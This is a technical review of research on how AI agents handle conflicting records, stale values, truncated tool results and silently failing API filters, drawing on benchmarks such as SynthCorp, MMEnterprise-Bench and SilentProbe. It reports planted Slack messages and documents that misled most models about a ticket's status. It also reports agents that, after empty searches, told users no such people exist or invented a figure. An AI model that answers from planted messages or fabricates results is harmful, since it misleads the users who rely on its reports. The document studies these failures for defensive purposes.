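StaleBench tests agent memory, where the system has to work out from the wording whether two sentences describe the same fact. A database usually makes this easier because rows about the same customer share an identifier, but the difficulty returns if the identifiers don't match. When later sentences used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", a system that overwrote facts by matching exact names put the current value first 16.9% of the time, down from 97.2%.

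Suppose a table keeps every past balance, and an agent's query returns $900 and $1,700 for Larkfield without the date column. Like a reader given two undated sentences, the agent can't tell which balance is more recent. The query should include the date or return only the latest row.

A database may also mark old rows as superseded, but this helps only if queries use the mark. Graphiti, a memory system, flags outdated facts but still returns them in its default search. Murshed found that this search ranked the current value first for 34.7% of questions, and that moving unflagged facts to the top raised the share to 83.3%.

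Overwriting can also go wrong, because the last version to arrive may not be the newest. When Murshed made the newest version arrive before its predecessor for a tenth of the facts, the current value came first for 87.5% of questions, down from 97.2%. When half of the facts arrived out of order, the share fell to 48.6%. Overwriting only when the incoming sentence had a later date prevented the loss, but that rule failed just as badly when Murshed shuffled the dates.

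Company imports can go wrong in the same way. If Larkfield's new balance of $900 reaches a replica before a delayed update carrying the old balance of $1,700, and the replica keeps whatever arrived last, it will hold $1,700. The agent will then see a single figure from a recently updated system, with no second version to suggest that the figure is out of date.

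## Simulated companies whose records disagree

Companies often keep old versions of their data on purpose. Auditors want the accounts as they stood on a given day, analysts copy tables to experiment on, and a team that moves to a new system may leave the old one running. An agent that searches a company's data can therefore find several figures that all seem to answer the same question.

It is hard to study how agents handle conflicting records in a real company, because sometimes nobody knows which figure is right. In a simulated company, like the one in ChurnBench, researchers can work out what really happened.

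### Why one fact has several versions

Many conflicting versions come from ordinary business events. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee shop that starts recording customers' choice of milk on its third day. The change leaves a frozen copy of the old sales table, a current table whose milk column is blank for the first two days, and a memo about the new menu.

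The half-filled column can mislead an agent even if it picks the right table. Suppose the shop sells 100 drinks a day for 14 days and a quarter contain oat milk. The column covers only the 1,200 drinks sold since the change, so it shows 300 oat drinks. An agent that divides 300 by all 1,400 drinks gets 21% instead of the correct 25%.

Other copies are made for reporting. In a simulated logistics company, an auditor freezes a copy of the invoice table on day 12, and a nightly copy of the bank transactions stops updating on day 18. A simulated bank keeps 12 month-end snapshots of its accounts, so an agent that sums across all 12 counts the same money many times.

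Different teams may also enter the same fact separately. *Era by Eon* (2026), another test built on a simulated company, includes a deal with one amount in Salesforce and another in HubSpot, which both track customers and sales. The agent must find out which amount the company's forecast uses, based on a property in the records that identifies the system of record.

### Conflicts between sources, dates and definitions

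Larkfield Dental's order 1047 is cancelled in one system and invoiced in another. These records conflict because at least one of them must be wrong. But balances of $1,700 on 30 November and $900 on 1 December are both right, and the agent only has to use the one for the date the question asks about.

Figures can also differ because people define them differently. Larkfield ordered goods worth $1,700 in November but paid nothing until December. A sales team that counts orders will report $1,700 for November, while a finance team that counts payments will report $0. Both are right, so choosing the newer or more official figure could give a manager the one they didn't need.

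Some differences in definition are very small. In SynthCorp's largest company, some shops include a 7.25% tax in their prices. Removing the tax from two $10 receipts separately gives $9.32 each, or $18.64 in total, while removing it from the combined $20 gives $18.65. On one question, the choice of method changed the totals by 24 to 35 cents. Zhang, Garg and colleagues accepted both methods as valid and reworded the question to specify one.

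### SynthCorp: a hidden log of what happened

To create a company with SynthCorp, a developer describes a business and chooses the kinds of mess it should have. A language model proposes events, which the developer can edit. The software turns each event into simple operations, such as adding rows or changing a table's columns, and runs them in order on a simulated calendar. This produces databases, documents and a catalogue that describes them. A log records every operation, but the agents being tested never see it.

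Several language models use the log to work out the correct answer to each question. They propose database queries and critique one another's choices for up to five rounds. Separate checks then compare the final query with the log. For example, the query must not read a frozen or abandoned table, and adding rows to a frozen copy must not change the query's answer.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues generated seven companies and 256 questions. They report accuracy for each company but not for each kind of mess, though they built most of the companies around one or two kinds, which allows a rough comparison. In the table, "layout only" means the model received the names and columns of the database tables but no documents. In the other columns, it worked as an agent that could search tables, documents and a glossary. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

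| Company | Mess requested | Opus 5.5, layout only | Opus 5.5, agent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agent | Gemma 4 26B, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coffee shop | Changed columns | 53.2 | 90.1 | 78.4 | 63.1 |
| Larger coffee shop | Changed columns | 77.4 | 84.9 | 69.9 | 64.5 |
| Logistics | Redundant tables, summaries | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 64.9 |
| Bank | Special terms | 65.4 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 64.1 |
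| Music store | Rules found only in documents | 15.5 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Insurer | Document rules, summaries, changed columns | 47.8 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 52.8 |
| Coffee chain | All five kinds | 54.3 | 89.2 | 71.0 | 34.9 |
| All | | 54.6 | 86.6 | 76.6 | 54.6 |

Without documents, Claude Opus 5.5 did worst at the music store, because only the documents explain which sales to ignore, such as nightly test purchases. At the logistics company, the correct tables had redundant copies for 63% of the questions, yet Opus scored 82.5% from the layout alone. Missing rules seem to have hurt this model more than extra copies did. The evidence is weak, though, because the logistics company has only 19 questions, the companies also differ in size and subject, and none has a clean version for comparison.

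Opus did slightly better overall (88.8%) when it could open the files directly. More than half of its failures had the right numbers in the wrong format, and counting those as correct raises its score to 94%. The real mistakes included reading a partial or stale table. In the coffee chain, for example, agents added up a table of five-minute sensor readings instead of using the daily visitor counts.

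One question about the chain asked for several figures as of 21 August, including the number of loyalty-scheme members in the Bronze tier. On 26 August, the company moved some members to other tiers and overwrote the old values. The current table therefore shows 880 Bronze members, but a history table shows 826 on 21 August. Opus answered 880 in all 12 runs, although it got the other seven columns right. The history table appeared twice in its search results, but Opus never queried it.

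The first version of the official answer was also 880. The models checking it found the mistake only because the log recorded the change on 26 August. Every Opus run had agreed with the wrong answer, so the log is better evidence here than agreement between agents and the official answer. Zhang, Garg and colleagues nevertheless take the high agreement between strong agents and the official answers as confirmation that those answers are right.

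### MMEnterprise-Bench: old versions left in place

*MMEnterprise-Bench* simulates 30 office projects in which people share results, make mistakes and correct them. It keeps the old versions among its 7,140 records, which include chat messages, emails, slides and images. Of its 1,613 questions, 212 concern conflicts between sources, 212 concern values at particular times, and 87 cannot be answered from the records.

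A separate program, not the model, picks the 10 or 50 records that best match the question, and the model answers from those. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 10 records, then with 50. "Lookup" questions ask for a fact stated in the records.

| Model | Lookup | Between sources | Between dates | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.5 / 77.6 | 36.3 / 55.2 | 32.5 / 56.1 | 65.5 / 72.4 |
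| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.4 / 76.5 | 35.4 / 52.8 | 33.5 / 54.2 | 63.2 / 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.9 / 78.0 | 28.8 / 46.7 | 30.2 / 54.2 | 87.4 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 / 76.9 | 27.4 / 49.1 | 28.8 / 50.9 | 74.7 / 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.1 / 73.9 | 22.6 / 35.8 | 20.3 / 38.7 | 75.9 / 71.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.1 / 71.3 | 14.2 / 26.4 | 21.2 / 33.0 | 73.6 / 63.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.7 / 69.8 | 19.8 / 26.4 | 19.8 / 30.2 | 55.2 / 47.1 |
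| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.6 / 60.8 | 12.7 / 19.3 | 13.2 / 16.0 | 19.5 / 14.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.4 / 66.4 | 15.6 / 24.1 | 19.3 / 23.1 | 36.8 / 29.9 |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 56.3 / 57.5 | 11.8 / 15.6 | 14.2 / 9.9 | 10.3 / 13.8 |

Every model did far worse on questions about conflicting records than on lookups. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had less trouble with other kinds of question. With 50 records, it scored between 67% and 74% on questions about authorship, calculation, comparison and interpretation.

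Much of the difficulty with conflicts probably comes from the search program. On average, its top 10 records included 41% of the evidence needed, and its top 50 included 57%. Conflict questions also require more records than lookups do. Conflicts between sources require 2.2 on average and conflicts between dates 2.9, compared with 1.3 for lookups. A model that receives only the old version of a figure can't detect that it conflicts with a newer one. Going from 10 to 50 records raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 19 points on conflicts between sources and 24 on dates, but by 10 on lookups.

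Models also confused related values. The memo that corrects an interview count to 34 also adds a new row with a value of 23. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34. In another project, a deadline moved from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but gave it again when asked for the original one.

The models rank differently on unanswerable questions. With 10 records, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly declined 87% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol only 66%. Six of the ten models did worse with 50 records than with 10, perhaps because more records contain more plausible wrong answers. The results don't separately count needless refusals on answerable questions, so a model could do well here by declining often.

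Many of the mistakes in the published examples are swapped digits, such as 43 for 34, 75.0 for 57.0 and 15,000 for 51,000. A model might recognise these as typing errors, but it would have no such clue if two balances differed because one system updated later.

### When a message contradicts the record

People also discuss business facts in chat messages and comments, which may contradict the official record. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested this with a support ticket. A user asked for the ticket's current status and told the agent to check two Slack channels for updates first. Zendesk, the company's support system, listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels claiming that someone had reopened it.

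Sixteen of the 19 models wrongly reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all three of its runs, though in one its note mentioned that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly in every run, and in one it noted that the ticket's Zendesk history showed no reopening.

Planted documents worked almost as well. One described a customer's open tickets as on hold and not to be counted, so a model that relied on it would report no open tickets when there were three. This document and two similar ones, all in different systems, each misled models in 42 or 43 of 57 runs.

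Sadon and colleagues advise agents to follow the record that the company relies on and to tell the user about the conflict. Telling the user is important because the official record may be out of date. A colleague could write "I'm reopening this ticket" in Slack a minute before doing it, and the user's request to check Slack first suggests that such news might be there. If the agent answers "solved in Zendesk, but two Slack messages say it was reopened", the user can check.

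An agent would also be wrong to ignore all comments. In another task, a customer claims in a comment that the company approved a 20% credit, but a staff note in a linked record shows that it did not. In a second version that looks the same, the staff did approve the credit, and an agent that refuses to report it fails.

### Labelled copies, and a warehouse with no copies

Choosing between copies is much easier when they are labelled. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (Zhang, Arık and colleagues, 2026) filled five databases with production, staging and testing copies of their tables. The staging copies had duplicated rows or missing values, and the testing copies held only a tenth of the rows. Descriptions such as "Clean PROD version" and "Dirty STG version" identified the copies.

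Their agent, which reads these descriptions before choosing tables, scored 93.5% on F1, a measure that rewards choosing all the right tables and no others. It had scored 95.8% on the original databases, so the copies lowered its score only slightly. A search that only matched descriptions to the question scored 30.0%. The experiment doesn't show how well the agent would choose tables without labels, which matters because companies often leave new tables undocumented.

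Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food-delivery company with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows in *Argo-Bench*. They deliberately left out abandoned tables that overlap with current ones, because including them would make the correct answer depend on unwritten conventions. Consultants who reviewed the design called this its biggest difference from their customers' systems. The best model succeeded on only 34.8% of 210 tasks, but this result does not measure how well it chooses between overlapping tables.

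One of its tasks does involve a difference in definition. A dashboard needs to separate the company's members from other customers. When a member's card is declined, the benefits stop after seven days, but the membership contract stays on file for weeks. Twenty-four of the failed runs used the contract dates, and seven of those got every other figure almost exactly right. The three successful runs used the billing history and compared the result with orders that had received a member benefit. In one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, found 1,057 orders from supposed members that had received no benefit, and started again.

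### Four rules for choosing

An agent could settle conflicts with a simple rule, but every simple rule fails somewhere.

| Rule | When it works | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | The value changes often and updates are dated | A clerk cancels Larkfield's order 1047 by mistake, so the newest entry is wrong |
| System of record wins | The company has named one and keeps it up to date | The main loyalty table holds current tiers, but the question is about 21 August |
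| Majority wins | The sources are independent | Two Slack channels outvote the one support system that is right |
| Report both | A person can decide, and nothing has to happen yet | Two agents leave a conflict open and then file contradictory reports |

In the last case, from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), two agents were investigating a security incident, and one agent's account of the network address involved did not match the logs. The agent handling the logs reasonably kept both possibilities open and left the evidence unchanged. But each agent then had to file a record. They had reported both versions to each other but had not settled which one to file, and their records gave different origins for the incident.

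None of these benchmarks compares agents that follow different rules, but the cases suggest a sensible order of checks. An agent should first check that the figures have the same definition and date, because figures that differ in either may not conflict. It can then look for an explicit correction or a named system of record. If it finds neither, it can report both figures, or a range like those from consistent query answering, and hold off on any action that depends on the difference.

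### How the benchmarks decide what is right

If a benchmark's official answer depends on one of these rules, an agent may score low partly because it followed a different rule.

| Benchmark | Basis of the official answer | Dependence on a rule |
|---|---|---|
| SynthCorp | The log of events and the tables it identifies as authoritative | Partial |
| MMEnterprise-Bench | The latest applicable correction, for questions about current values | Strong for current values, weak for past ones |
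| Era by Eon, planted messages | The company's generated records | Complete: the official record always beats the message |
| Metadata reasoning | The copy labelled as production | Complete, but the labels reveal the rule |
| Argo-Bench | The simulated events | None for overlapping tables, because it has none |

The instructions for writing MMEnterprise-Bench's questions distinguish a value's latest correction from its last mention. If someone corrects a figure on Monday and a colleague repeats the old one on Tuesday, Monday's figure is the official answer. Some questions need no rule for choosing between values, because the agent only has to identify which records disagree.

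The benchmarks also differ in how they treat an agent that reports both conflicting values. SynthCorp's marking ignores extra columns, so an agent that returned both 826 and 880 for the Bronze members, in separate columns, could pass. In the ticket test, the agent must submit one status and can mention the conflict only in a note, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed even in the run where its note mentioned both statuses.

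## What recorded runs show about cut-off results

In the simulated companies, models often missed a correction because the search program never returned it. Something similar happens in everyday use, when tools and harnesses shorten long results. Researchers can study this without staging it, by searching logs of past runs for results that exceeded a limit and checking what the agents did next. Most of these logs come from agents that write or debug software, so they are an imperfect guide to agents that query customer records.

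### How often harnesses cut results

The share of results that a harness cuts depends heavily on its length limit. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults by reading Linux kernel traces, which are detailed records of what an operating system did. Its harness cut any result longer than 6,000 characters, which affected 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%) over 720 runs. The model had room for more text, since the longest prompt in any run filled less than 6% of its context window.

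*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents in two harnesses, one of which allows 100,000 characters by default. Only 518 of 56,164 results (0.9%) contained a truncation notice, but they came from 367 runs, so 61% of runs had at least one. The true number of truncated results may be higher, because a search for notices misses any result that was cut without one.

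### How a character cap deletes a whole field

Many tools return JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A harness with a simple character cap turns the result into text, keeps the first 6,000 characters and discards the rest, wherever the cut falls. The fields normally come in the same order, so the cap removes the same ones each time.

Suppose a tool returns 100 of Larkfield Dental's orders followed by 50 payments, at 60 characters per record, or about 9,000 characters in all. If an agent receives only the first 6,000, it sees 99 orders, most of the hundredth, and no payments, so it might conclude that Larkfield has never paid. The cut text also lacks its closing brackets, so ordinary software can't parse it, although a language model can still read it.

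A developer could easily miss this problem because the tool works correctly when the whole result fits, as it does for a customer with 40 orders and 20 payments.

A row-aware cut keeps only complete records and closes the brackets properly. One way to do this is to divide the space between the lists:

| Method | Orders kept (of 100) | Payments kept (of 50) | Valid JSON? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6,000 characters | 99 and a fragment | 0 | No |
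| Whole rows from each list | 64 | 32 | Yes |

The second version takes 5,760 characters, which leaves room for a note that 36 orders and 18 payments are missing. An agent that adds up the 64 orders will still get the wrong total, but it can see that payments exist and that it needs to fetch more rows.

Sehgal and colleagues found this pattern in their logs. One list of containers (isolated packages of running software) reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. They also ran 864 recorded results through both the character cap and the row-aware cut. The cap broke every result that exceeded the limit, while the row-aware cut broke none.

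In the worst case, from a real system with 21 containers, a single listing was 33,370 characters long. The cap kept 30 of the 118 records in the first list and none of the 128 in the second, which contained the evidence of the fault.

Other software has the same weakness. Sehgal and colleagues read the code of seven agent packages and found two that cut results by position. Langchain-core keeps the first 500 characters of some outputs, and smolagents removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Three packages don't cut tool results at all, so a long result can fill the context window. Only one package had a truncation function that keeps whole lines and adds a notice of the cut.

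### Whether the missing data caused wrong answers

The agent's mistakes closely matched the missing fields. Faults that started a new process appeared in the list that remained, and the agent correctly diagnosed between 40 and 55 out of 60. Faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the list that the cap removed, and the agent correctly diagnosed between 0 and 24 out of 60.

This may not be cause and effect, since the second kind of fault may simply be harder to diagnose. Comparing runs from before and after the repair wouldn't settle the question, because Sehgal and colleagues gave the agent two new analysis tools at the same time. To test it, they put the faulty cut back and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the results for faults that started a new process.

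| Version | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Median computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-aware cut | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 |
| Character cap | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 |
| Character cap, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 |
| Reverse order, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 |

The researchers had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because it removed the faulty process from every listing. The agent still found the process every time, although the truncation meant it had to do extra work. The process accounted for 14% of all kernel events, more than any other, so it appeared near the top of every table the agent computed for itself.

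The outcome might differ for a fault with no such second route. In the system with 21 containers, the faulty one was among five that each produced about 1.4% of events. The agent identified it in three of six runs with whole results and in none of the five runs with the character cap. This is weak evidence that the cap mattered, because if it had no effect, all three correct answers would still fall in the runs with whole results about 12% of the time. Sehgal and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as an open question.

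An agent that can reach Larkfield's payments only through a search endpoint may have no second route either.

### Agents that never asked for the next page

In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied the logs of an MCP program that connects coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, to seven online services, including project trackers and a code host. The program shortens long results before the agent sees them. Long results were common, with 28% of requests for the code changes in a proposed update returning more than 8,000 tokens. Every service offered pagination, but no agent used a pagination cursor to request a second chunk.

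This zero is hard to interpret because Petrova and colleagues don't report how many results were shortened. With 30 shortened results, the true rate of paging could be as high as 10%, but with 3,000 it could hardly exceed 0.1%. The finding also covers only requests with an explicit cursor, so an agent that ran a narrower search would not count. The paper doesn't describe what notice, if any, the agents received that more results were available.

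Petrova and colleagues say that the finding does not carry over to two other collections of logs, but the paper's Appendix J shows that nobody checked whether agents in those collections asked for more pages. Two other teams ran the same anonymising program on their own Claude Code logs, from 689 and 221 sessions, and shared only summary statistics about file searches. In the larger collection, the file the agent needed came first in 35.4% of searches, close to the 36.7% in the original logs. The statistics didn't cover paging, so the finding has been neither confirmed nor contradicted outside one program's logs.

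Agents page through results in some settings, but not always consistently. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a run in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where the task was to add all of a user's friends and coworkers on Venmo, a payment app. The agent had a stored rule to page through every list, 20 items at a time. It followed the rule for the list of existing Venmo friends but called the contact search only once, at the default page size of five results. The search returned five of six friends, and the agent never added the sixth. It had tried to read the documentation that gives the default, but the request failed and it didn't try again.

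Stopping after the first chunk often does little harm in programming, because the agent usually needs one particular file. Petrova and colleagues simulated file searches for 500 programming tasks. When the search found the right file, it was among the first ten results 86% of the time. Ranking the file first more often didn't significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models they tested, so its exact position in the chunk seems to matter little. Stopping early does more harm when the question is about Larkfield's total orders, because every missing row changes the answer.

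### Notices that tell the agent what to do next

When a harness cuts off a result, it can add a bare notice or one with guidance, such as advice to narrow the search. Kumar and Pandey analysed logs that contain both kinds. Agents narrowed their query in the next step after 76.9% of the 468 guided notices and 44.0% of the 50 bare ones. No agent repeated the same command, and only one ended its run immediately after a guided notice.

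Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The 44.0% rate is imprecise because it comes from only 50 bare notices, but its 95% confidence interval, about 31% to 58%, is well below 76.9%.

However, the comparison was not randomised. The harness determined which notice an agent received, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, guided notices might have followed searches, which are easy to narrow, while bare ones followed the output of a long program. Kumar and Pandey call the evidence observational, and they don't compare the two notices within the same harness and model. The published collection also excludes runs that reached their step limit, so it may leave out agents that got stuck after a result was cut off.

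Narrowing a query doesn't always recover the lost data, and the study didn't measure whether it did. An agent that searches only for Larkfield's orders from 20 to 30 November will get the wrong total for the month. When the task is to find a total, a notice should therefore tell the agent to cover the whole original range. The harness in the Era by Eon test of planted messages cuts results off at 32,000 characters, with a message to narrow the query or read the result page by page. The instructions shared by most tasks also warn that a partial page is not a count. Sadon and colleagues didn't test how much these messages help.

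### Full results that agents leave unopened

Some harnesses keep the full result available to the agent after cutting it off. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, cuts results at 100,000 characters but lets the agent search the full text or read it in pages of 10,000 characters. The agent can recover the missing text if it uses either option.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared putting long reports from a water-chemistry simulator directly into the prompt, shortened if necessary, with saving them to a file that the agent could search. When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42–60% of runs and instead answered from smaller output files that they had defined themselves.

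Those smaller files did contain the answer. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The extra digits caused trouble on multiple-choice questions, where such a value could fall between two options. Overall, the agents computed the correct value about as often with either method but chose it as their answer less often when the report was in a file.

Agents also rarely retrieve older results that a harness has removed from a long conversation. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared agents with and without a tool for restoring such results, using the same tasks and models. Agents never called the tool in 36 of the 64 settings where they had it. On average, success was 0.36 percentage points lower with the tool, which is effectively no difference. A coding agent can often read a file again,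 though, so a restore tool might still help when a query is slow or its data have since changed.

### Five results taken as all of them

An agent may treat a cut-off result as complete. In WorkBench, a test of 690 office tasks such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records, many search tools return at most five results, and the tool descriptions state this limit. Even so, *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports a failure in which a search returned five calendar events and the model treated them as the full list. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake in another test, stopping at exactly ten orders.

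A result that exactly fills its limit is a strong sign of truncation. In the earlier ten-row example, the probability of truncation was 40 in 41. The model in WorkBench had both the limit and the five events in its context, so it could have worked out that it needed to search again.

Styles and Miller say that the limit still "occasionally" trips up leading models, but they don't count how often. Claude Fable 5, the best model, completed 97.7% of the tasks and failed only 16 for any reason, so the limit can't trip it up often. The best agent in 2024 completed 43%, though the researchers have since corrected parts of the test and replaced its harness.

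One of those corrections concerned truncation. Some tasks asked the agent to give work to the person with the fewest or most tasks. The agent couldn't find out who that was, because each search returned at most five results and no tool listed everyone. Styles and Miller raised the limit for task searches to 200. Before that change, a log would have shown an agent failing after a truncated search, even though no agent could have succeeded except by luck.

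### Incomplete answers without a known cut

A much larger set of runs seems to show agents stopping too early. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks using tools from 121 MCP servers. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 54,000 runs. A program checked every run against requirements, such as calling a particular tool or producing a particular value, that were drawn from an earlier successful run.

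The program labels a missing value "incomplete aggregation", a category that made up 49% of failures. Another 32% came from never reaching a necessary tool, and 18% from giving a tool wrong arguments.

The 49% does not measure truncation, because a value may also be missing if the agent never looked for it or expressed it differently. For example, one task asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google and requires certain terms in the final message, including "fundamentals", so a good answer without that word would fail.

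Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that some of these failures result from deliberately strict scoring. They had people review the results of one of the stronger models, and the reviewers would have passed 230 of the 461 attempts that the scoring program failed. The 461 attempts covered every kind of failure, so the share that reviewers would have passed within "incomplete aggregation" could be higher or lower than half.

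The test is also badly suited to measuring pagination. To give every model the same data, it replays recorded tool results instead of contacting the servers. An agent that asks for a second page the original run never requested may get an error, or it could get the first page again if its request is similar enough to the recorded one. Either way, it would gain nothing by asking for the second page.

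### What logs can establish

Logs clearly show what an agent did after a result was cut off, as long as they record the cut, but many don't. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a trial on 12 coding tasks that compared a limit of 100,000 bytes per result with one of 30,000. The logs kept only a 2,000-character preview of each result, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any result had reached the lower limit. The two sets of runs were also done on different days, with different numbers of repeats. An earlier version of the paper ruled out truncation as an explanation for the differences between harnesses, but the later version calls the trial inconclusive.

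Sehgal and colleagues could calculate how often each field survived because their logs contained both the full result and the text that the model received. If a log contains only the text that the model received, researchers can't tell from it what the harness removed. Recording each result's original length would at least show that something was missing.

Even a complete log seldom shows that truncation caused a wrong answer, because long results tend to come from harder questions. Suppose an agent reports the right balance for 90% of customers whose records fit within the limit and 60% of those whose records don't. Customers in the second group have more orders, and probably more cancellations and part-payments, so the agent might have done worse on them even if it had seen every row.

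A company could find out by raising only the limit and rerunning the same questions. Sehgal and colleagues plan a fuller experiment of this kind, using a fault that leaves evidence in only one place and that the agent can diagnose from complete data. They will vary only how the model receives the result: whole, cut by characters, cut by rows, or in pages on request.

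## Audits of the interfaces that agents call

Logs show what happens to a result after a tool returns it. If the tool ran a different query from the one the agent requested, the log still records an ordinary success. Researchers can find such failures by testing the tools themselves or by comparing what a tool did with what it reported.

### Four calls to one search endpoint

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that searches for people by job level and company size. Every response had status code 200 (success), and none contained an error.

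| Call | Company size | Job level | People found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| Second | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
| Third | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| Fourth | no filter | `vp` | 160,884 |

The service uses `vp` for vice president and writes ranges with a comma, so only the first call searches correctly for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The second uses a synonym and finds nobody. The third writes the range with a hyphen, so the server ignores the size filter and returns the same count as for the fourth call, which has no size filter.

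The third result is probably the most dangerous. An empty result may make a careful agent suspicious, but 160,884 looks normal even though it is almost six times too high. If the order search at Larkfield Dental's supplier ignored misspelt date filters, an agent that misspelt the filter when asking for November's total would get the total for all months.

### Detecting a discarded filter

A single response can't show whether the server used a filter, so Li and colleagues compared the number of results and the first five rows from three calls: one without the filter, one with a valid value, and one with a variant of that value.

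| Result of the call with the variant | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An error | Explicit failure |
| The same as with the valid value | The server understood the variant |
| Empty, although the valid value finds rows | Silent failure: empty result |
| The same as without the filter | Silent failure: discarded filter |
| Anything else | Silent failure: reinterpreted value |

The comparison works only if the valid value changes the result. It didn't for 42 of the 135 parameters tested, so Li and colleagues excluded them. The servers may have been ignoring some of those parameters altogether, which would make the reported number of silent failures too low.

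Live data can also change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042 two calls later. The researchers therefore sent the unfiltered call twice, allowed for small differences, and dropped five endpoints whose results didn't repeat. Without that step, they would have counted 17 more silent failures that may have been noise.

### Which mistakes produce an error

The main test made 219 calls to 27 vendors, with mistakes that a language model might make, such as synonyms, changed capitalization and misspelt parameter names. The servers interpreted 47 of the variants correctly. The outcome of the rest depended on the schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's parameters. Some schemas contain a rule that software can check, such as a list of legal values or a maximum, while others give the rule only in a sentence written for people.

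| Form of the rule | Explicit errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable by software | 111 | 0 |
| Stated only in prose | 17 | 44 |

Li and colleagues reached all the vendors through Monid, a service that gives access to many data providers and checks each request against the schema before forwarding it. Monid produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The result therefore doesn't show that vendors with better schemas handle mistakes more honestly. An agent that calls a vendor directly might get a silent failure even when the schema lists the legal values, unless the vendor or the harness enforces the list.

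Monid's error messages were also more useful because they identified the faulty parameter and listed its legal values. All 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent would have to guess what to change.

Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions. Only 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, and 7.5% had a list of legal values. Many of the others may not need a list, since a parameter such as a customer's name has no fixed set of values. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared in prose but not in the schema, which is a better sign of trouble. Parameters with a fixed vocabulary described only in prose made up 0.3% of public parameters but 2.4% of those available through Monid. Li and colleagues suggest that people write descriptions for agents by hand, while software generates many public ones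 from code that already contains the list.

### What agents told users after an empty result

Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The search tool had a department filter that accepted at least 18 terms, but its description gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that silently returned nothing. With two other filters, whose descriptions listed every accepted term, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts, so they could evidently use unfamiliar terms once they had seen them.

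In a further test, the agents could read the result, make more calls and answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result:

| What the agent did | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Tried another value | 12% |
| Found any rows by doing so | 0% |
| Told the user that no such people exist | 41% |
| Invented a figure | 12% |

One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another was an estimate of 5 to 7 million, a figure that did not come from the tool. Most answers included some hedging, and 28% were flat denials that such people exist.

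More retries would not have helped much. Agents looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was `it`. One agent looking for engineers removed the filter, got 42,619,384 people of every profession, and then tried "technology". Removing a filter is a reasonable way to check whether it caused an empty result, as long as the agent doesn't report the unfiltered count as the answer.

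### Adding the legal values to the schema

When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the schema, failures with the department filter fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Only 3 of the models' 395 calls used a value outside the supplied lists.

A failure here means a search that silently went wrong, so zero failures doesn't show that the models found the right people. None of the accepted terms the researchers discovered means "engineering". A model asked for engineers would have to choose a nearby term such as `it` and might leave out most engineers.

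A used-car service has a similar problem. Its description lists only "used or new", although it also accepts `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for them, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts, and the search returned 21 plausible rows. The three-call comparison can't detect this mistake, because the request is valid and the server answers it correctly. Listing all three values in the schema eliminated the mistake.

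### Evidence from outside Monid

SilentProbe's live tests cover a convenience sample of cheap, read-only endpoints available through Monid, which is run by an organisation the researchers are affiliated with. The agent tests cover only three vendors, and all the empty results came from one of them. Some models filled in every available field in that vendor's tool, including ones they had no information for, so Li and colleagues reduced it from 20 parameters to three, but agents in actual use may be given all 20.

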